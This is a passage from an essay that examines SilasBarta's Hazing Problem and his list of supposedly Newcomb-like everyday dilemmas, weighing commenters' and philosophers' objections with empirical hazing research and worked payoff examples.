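In the Hazing Problem, no agent can penalise the one before. Real newcomers often can penalise their hazers by reporting them. Parks and Burgess's *Hazing in the United States Military* describes the case of Travis Alton, a cadet at Texas A&M University whose parents alerted the university to hazing in his drill team. The university suspended nine older cadets and later expelled them. Alton had at first denied the abuse, and later said he did so because other cadets pressured him. He had also applied to become one of the team's student advisers. In a Marine Corps case, victims of a noncommissioned officer initially denied the hazing because he had threatened them. When hazers can silence newcomers, real hazing is closer to SilasBarta's model.

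Outsiders impose penalties too. At least 44 American states have laws against hazing, and Cimino and Thomas list fraternity chapter closures, expulsion, lawsuits and criminal charges among the possible consequences. With the payoffs used earlier, a hazed agent gains only 1 by hazing, so even a follower of CDT would stop if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeded 1.

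It is less clear how well actual penalties work. Alfred University found that American college athletes were at greater risk of hazing in states with no law against it, but those states may differ in other ways. In a separate article, Parks writes that researchers favour making punishment more certain over making it more severe, but notes that there is little empirical work on what would curb hazing.

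Pressure from the group works in the opposite direction, by making it harder to stop. Waldron (2015) surveyed 287 high-school and college athletes and found that stronger team norms were associated with higher odds of both mild and severe hazing. According to a summary of that research in Texas A&M University-Commerce's *College Athletes' Views on Sports Bullying and Hazing*, many athletes go along with a team's norm even if they disagree with it. Among the Norwegian soldiers, hazing others correlated more strongly with believing that most seniors hazed recruits (0.40) than with having been hazed (0.30). Østvik and Rudmin point out that people tend to overestimate how common their own behaviour is, so some soldiers may have formed the belief because they hazed.

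The decision to haze is not always the individual's, either. Parks and Burgess report a study of a military police academy in Bahia, Brazil, where supervisors authorised senior trainees to haze the new ones. A senior trainee who refused to haze would have gone against the institution as well as a custom.

Tradition seems to protect the practice of hazing more than it protects any particular ordeal. Cimino and Thomas asked members of one fraternity to imagine running a club's initiation, with permission to change it. Members rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that something else could replace each of four ordeals without making the initiation less effective. Average agreement ranged from 5.08 for an ice bath to 5.78 for mockery while undressed. Some members may have been thinking of harmless replacements. Elizabeth Allan, writing for StopHazing in August 2026, argues that groups can keep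 initiations and traditions without humiliating anyone. SilasBarta's choice between hazing and stopping leaves out that option.

### Advice and explanation

Under SilasBarta's model, you should refuse to haze if your choice is closely enough linked to the choices of those before you. The fact that people haze doesn't count against this conclusion, because they may be choosing badly. Many victims never haze, but this doesn't show that people follow UDT, since those victims may fear punishment, lack an opportunity or dislike hurting others.

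The model is much weaker as an explanation of hazing. In the model, a hazed agent who looks only at the present will haze, but this follows directly from the assumption that such agents prefer hazing to stopping. Researchers are trying to explain that preference, and the motives they propose, such as conformity and distrust of newcomers, don't depend on which decision theory anyone follows.

The model also omits the most ordinary reason to stop, concern for the newcomer. With the earlier payoffs, you gain 1 by hazing, and a newcomer who will go on to haze someone else loses 9. If you care about the newcomer even one eighth as much as yourself, you should refuse. You can reach that conclusion using CDT, without believing your choice is linked to anyone else's.

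## Do other everyday practices have the same structure?

On 25 March 2011, SilasBarta posted a list of fifteen entries, including hazing, to LessWrong. He argued that many familiar dilemmas resemble Newcomb's problem, and wrote for readers who saw no reason to discuss anything as unrealistic as Omega. The list runs roughly from the most realistic case, natural selection, to the least, counterfactual mugging.

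SilasBarta sees a "common thread" in the entries: you would be in a position to enjoy some benefit only if you were someone who would cause yourself a smaller harm in certain branches, including bad ones. The benefit may be only a better chance of something, and in many entries it depends on other people deciding as you do.

| Practice | The larger benefit | What you must be willing to do |
|---|---|---|
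| Expensive punishment | Living with little crime | Punish crimes even at a net loss to yourself |
| Voting | Having humans rather than "lizards" in government | Go to the trouble of voting, though one vote hardly ever matters |
| Cheating on tests | Being able to show others your ability | Give up an undeserved high score |
| Shoplifting | Good shops with low prices and light security | Leave the goods alone even when you could get away with stealing |
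| Hazing | Being hazed less often | Give up the satisfaction of hazing after someone has hazed you |
| Akrasia | Freedom from bad habits | Put up with the discomfort of not feeding a habit you have |

SilasBarta says you cause the harm but not the benefit. He uses "cause" in a technical sense, in which an effect must come after the act. In theories that leave time out, the effect must instead be downstream of the act in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. Taking one box doesn't cause the predictor to fill it in this sense, though it may feel natural to say that it does.

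His earlier post, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, proposes an explanation for this behaviour. In its version of Parfit's hitchhiker, Omega rescues only people who will pay it one cent afterwards, so every survivor pays despite having nothing more to gain. SilasBarta calls this a Parfitian filter and argues that natural selection is another. Parents who were unwilling to make sacrifices for their children left fewer descendants, so most people alive today are willing to make them. He suggests that evolution favoured minds that could act without any future benefit to themselves, and that people experience such acts as moral duties.

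### Is the formula too broad?

One commenter asked whether the formula covers an ordinary favourable bet, with an equal chance of losing $5 or winning $6. It does, because you can't win the $6 unless you are willing to lose the $5. SilasBarta accepted that a bet fits if the gain is larger than the loss, and said that it becomes counterfactual mugging if the gain is large enough.

But counterfactual mugging is puzzling because Omega asks for the money after you have lost the coin toss, not because of the size of the gain, and the formula has no term for when you decide.

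Another commenter proposed a stricter test, that a problem is Newcomb-like only if CDT fails in it because the outcome depends on what you would decide and not only on what you do. The commenter thought many of SilasBarta's examples were ordinary problems restated in the language of TDT. Someone replied that CDT does fail in them on average, because people who consider only what their acts cause will live in a world where communication is harder and trade costs more. That may be true of a whole society of such people, but it doesn't follow that one of them would do better by changing.

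A reader pointed out that several entries are true only if the second "you" in the formula means "many people in your society". For example, crime is low because many people support punishment, whatever you yourself do. SilasBarta replied that if you would ignore harm to others, you probably already live among more people who ignore it, since some of them think as you do.

The reply works only if your decision gives you new evidence about other people. Voting is a good test of this condition. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* calls it perhaps the most realistic Newcomb-like problem, because a large electorate probably includes some people similar to you. But a commenter on SilasBarta's list observed that we can see how many people vote, and that this is much better evidence than one's own decision. Past turnout doesn't settle what people will do next time, so your decision may still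 add some evidence, but for most voters it can't add much.

Another critic agreed that hazing, cheating and shoplifting belong together, but said that these examples rely on a "Kantian reference class fallacy", the mistake of reasoning that because everyone gains if everyone behaves well, you will gain if you do. The reference class here is the group of people whose decisions you assume will match yours. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow, and SilasBarta cites him in the entries on lying and cheating. The objection doesn't apply where people really do reason alike, but real hazers may not, which makes SilasBarta's argument doubtful in their case.

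### Can reputation and deterrence explain the same conduct?

SilasBarta argued that a society that counts only future consequences is easy to exploit. A criminal can tell the judge that the crime is in the past and that punishment would be expensive. A commenter countered that the judge could reply that hanging a murderer prevents further murders and deters others. On this view, the later effects of punishment justify its expense.

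SilasBarta didn't think deterrence could explain everything. He noted that a punishment can deter people even if nobody has ever used it, and that past punishments stop deterring people if the authorities promise not to punish future offenders. The commenter rightly saw no difficulty in this. People are deterred by the expectation of punishment, which a believable threat can create and a promise of leniency can remove.

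The causal account has more trouble when punishing is a net loss even after counting deterrence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that punishing an offender costs a town 10 and prevents later crimes that would cost it 6, but that being known in advance as a town that always punishes would prevent crimes that would cost it 20. After a crime, officials who follow CDT let the offender go, and criminals who can foresee this will commit more crimes. This case really is like Parfit's hitchhiker, but it requires criminals to foresee what the officials would do, not just see what they have done. Even then, officials who follow CDT would choose to pass a law in advance that took the choice away from them.

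The first commenter on the Parfitian-filter post thought evolution had changed people's preferences but not how they make decisions. On this view, people dislike breaking promises and are bad at hiding lies, so CDT can handle every step of Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees no sign of deceit and offers a lift, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money.

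SilasBarta compared two theories of why parents make sacrifices for their children. In the first, parents value their children's welfare. In the second, they value only their own but are limited to decision theories that survive natural selection. He said that both predict the same behaviour, and he preferred the second because it makes fewer assumptions. That advantage is doubtful, since selection that favours sacrifice for children would also favour parents who love them. If the theories do predict the same behaviour, the sacrifices can't show that parents are following anything like TDT.

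Shoplifting raised the same dispute. SilasBarta compared merchants to Newcomb's predictor, because they open shops only where they expect few enough people to steal. He asked how CDT could explain why most people don't steal when it is easy to get away with. Commenters denied that it is easy, and said people fear being caught and shamed, or would lose more in self-respect than they gained in goods. One suggested that people worry about their reputations more than they need to because their ancestors couldn't easily move away and start again.

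SilasBarta answered that security stops only some thieves, so shops still depend on other people not stealing when they could. If those people overestimate the risk of getting caught, he added, that useful mistake needs explaining too. His explanation was that places with honest norms, or with exaggerated fears of getting caught, prosper and outcompete the rest. This might explain how honesty spreads, but the explanation is causal and doesn't depend on what an honest customer is thinking. Merchants also differ from Omega in that they predict the behaviour of a whole neighbourhood rather than your individual choice, so the shop will be there tomorrow whether or not you steal from it today.

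### Why don't students cheat more?

The most detailed argument was about cheating on tests. One commenter said that supervisors, not students, generally limit how much cheating goes on. In this view, students care more about getting caught with notes on their hands than about whether widespread cheating will make the results worthless, and supervisors watch more closely when a test is important.

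SilasBarta replied that cheating is a matter of degree, and that he wasn't claiming tests would disappear if you cheated. Students could always cheat more than they do, and the less cheating examiners expect, the more informative a result is. Students can smuggle in notes when supervisors check hands, and a clever student can send the answers in a hidden code even when supervisors search everyone. He argued that any explanation of why students stop short of this has to rely partly on their acting as if their own choice were correlated with everyone else's.

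He needs a situation like this one, in which 100 students have certificates worth 100 each if nobody cheats. Each cheater gains 10 from a better grade but reduces the value of everyone's certificate by 1, including their own. Cheating therefore leaves a student 9 better off, so one who considers only its effects will cheat. If all 100 cheat, each ends up with 10 instead of 100.

Suppose you think that a fraction *s* of the other 99 students will decide as you do, and that your decision tells you nothing about the rest. Cheating gains you 9 directly but goes along with a loss of 99*s*, so you should refuse if *s* is more than one eleventh. A student who follows CDT ignores that loss but would also refuse if there were a one-in-ten chance of a penalty worse than 90. So if nobody in a class cheats, it could be because the students think their choices are linked or because they fear being caught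 by the supervisor.

The argument from degree doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because more ambitious cheating is also more trouble. Hidden codes take practice and need an accomplice who might talk. The commenter answered that cheating more isn't worth it to students, and that they do sometimes ruin tests, just as fishermen sometimes destroy the stocks they depend on. SilasBarta's account predicts restraint only among students who see their choices as linked, and he offered no evidence that real students do.

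### Is akrasia a way of hazing yourself?

Akrasia looks like a better case for SilasBarta, since your past and future selves are more likely than anyone else to reason like you. A comment under the hazing post compared hazing with procrastination. You would most like your past self not to have put the work off, but if it did, you would rather put it off again than break the habit. The commenter concluded that you should never procrastinate, whatever your past self did, although in cases involving other people, the answer should depend on how closely their decisions match yours.

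SilasBarta used the same idea to defend his list. An addict's first choice is to have no addiction, the second is to have one and feed it, and the last is to have one and resist it. He called akrasia a special case of hazing in which your later self is the victim.

A critic objected that this was ordinary "no pain, no gain". Resisting a habit today causes you to be freer of it later, whereas a hazed agent who stops the practice gains nothing from stopping. The critic explained akrasia by hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing delayed rewards in which preferences can reverse as a reward draws near.

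In one example from the discussion, you count a reward at its full value now, half in one month, a third in two and a quarter in three. If a cake is worth 10 and a bottle of wine 15, you prefer wine in three months (3.75) to cake in two (3.33). But if you use the same fractions two months later, you prefer cake today (10) to wine next month (7.5). Someone could charge you to swap the cake for the wine, then charge you again to swap back.

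Under exponential discounting, each month's delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so the preference never reverses. The critic proposed curing akrasia by using CDT with exponential discounting. Another commenter cited a paper by Sozou to defend hyperbolic discounting as a sensible response to the risk that a promised reward never comes. The critic answered that a promise deserves more trust once it has survived two months. If the fractions reflect that risk, wine one month away should now count at three quarters of its value, or 11.25, and you should still want the wine.

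SilasBarta objected that even with exponential discounting, you can wish that your past self had done what you don't want to do now. He was right, as another invented example shows. Suppose you lose 9 points each day you feed a habit, and 20 on the day you quit but nothing afterwards. With the hyperbolic fractions above, applied to days, quitting today is a loss of 20 and waiting until tomorrow is a loss of 9 + 10 = 19, so you wait. From today's point of view, quitting tomorrow is a loss of 10 and waiting one more day is a loss of 4.5 + 6.67 = 11.17, so you plan to quit tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes you will put it off again.

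An exponential discounter who values each day at half the day before also waits, but never plans to quit, because feeding the habit forever has a discounted cost of 18. This person breaks no resolutions, but still has the habit and wishes an earlier self had dealt with it.

This supports SilasBarta's point about regret but not the comparison with hazing. The exponential discounter keeps the habit because they care little about later days. A follower of CDT who valued tomorrow at more than 11/20 of today would quit. In the Hazing Problem, a selfish follower of CDT has no reason to stop, however patient they are, because the benefits of stopping go to other people.

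### Do Newcomb problems happen in real life?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, thinks that most decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like. People reveal how they will behave through their expressions, posture and tone of voice, and others act on what they notice. The signals can be imperfect, as long as you would have given off different ones if you were going to act differently.

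One of his examples is a job interview. The interviewer hires candidates who look confident, and the job is worth $100,000. Candidates who look shy aren't hired, and if they then act boldly, the interviewer laughs at them, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates who will be timid look shy when they arrive, and those who will be bold look confident. Once the interview has started, being timid can save a candidate $10 and can't cost them anything. A follower of CDT who reasons this way is timid, so they looked shy on arrival and get nothing.

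The interview is closer to Newcomb's problem than shoplifting is, because the interviewer is judging one specific candidate. But it is unclear how much a face reveals about a later decision. A commenter on Soares's post imagined a hitchhiker who reaches town and then hears a new argument against paying. The hitchhiker could then keep the money without having looked dishonest in the desert. Soares says that people usually do well in these situations because they value honour and fairness. He also says that a CDT candidate who foresaw the interview would commit to being bold.

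*Newcomb's problem happened to me*, another LessWrong post, describes a marriage proposal as a real case of the problem, with about 90% certainty in place of Omega's perfect prediction. Before proposing, Joe committed himself never to leave Kate if they married. Because he made the commitment beforehand, CDT could have recommended it too.

Lending is a more common example. *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life*, an essay from April 2026, describes a $1,000 loan on which the borrower owes $1,200 at the end of the year. The lender acts as the predictor, refusing anyone it expects to default. According to the essay, lenders can also sue or damage a defaulter's credit rating, but prediction is their main protection.

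It also argues that the predictor needn't be very accurate. With Newcomb's usual prizes and a predictor that is right 51% of the time, people who take one box average $510,000 and people who take both average $491,000. A loan requires much more accuracy, because the borrower gains less from it. Suppose that repaying $1,200 next year feels like giving up $800 today, so an honest borrower gains $200 and a defaulter who escapes all penalties gains $1,000. Honesty then pays better only if the lender judges more than five in six applicants of each kind correctly. The lender must also detect the borrower's intentions. If it looks only at income, an applicant's decision to repay doesn't affect whether they get the loan.

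In October 2025 a blogger criticized SilasBarta's list, calling the formula vague and pointing out that many people cheat on tests and go on taking them. The blogger also argued that nobody can rationally believe they are in Newcomb's problem, because to know that a prediction will match your act, you must know either what both are or how some mechanism links them. If the mechanism settles your act regardless of your reasoning, you have no decision to make. If your reasoning can still change the act, the blogger said, you can't know in advance that the prediction will match.

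That last step is mistaken, as Yudkowsky's example of two calculators shows. You can know that they will display the same answer before you know what it is. Likewise, a predictor who copied your reasoning could be reliable while your reasoning still determined what you did. The criticism of the list is stronger, because SilasBarta rarely identifies anything in ordinary life that copies your reasoning so closely.

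Philosophers have had a similar dispute. In Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection, José Luis Bermúdez asks whether the problem exists. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains that Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different acts. Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases you can learn everything available about the prediction before you choose. Your act then gives you no new evidence about it, so the two theories agree. For example, once you have noticed that you are inclined to vote, voting is no further evidence that people like you will turn out.

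In *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the collection, Spencer reports that the other contributors argue or assume that such problems are possible, and that Robert Grafstein seems to think the world is full of them. Briggs took a position closer to Bermúdez's in the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, arguing that cases that divide the theories are rare and that redescribing the problem often deals with them.

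A weakness in Bermúdez's argument is that people may not know their own motives well enough. Schwarz makes this objection to a related argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* and describes an experiment that might work. You take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes, and then choose between one box and two. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 only if you took one box then. The transparent box contains $10. You needn't be certain of any of this, and Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident.

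The Hazing Problem fails Bermúdez's test whether or not real cases exist, because followers of both EDT and CDT haze once they know that someone has hazed them. SilasBarta disagrees with both theories. Interviews and loans also don't give a hazed agent a reason to stop. An interviewer or lender tries to judge what you will do before deciding how to treat you, but agent *n* − 1 decides whether to haze without considering what agent *n* will do.
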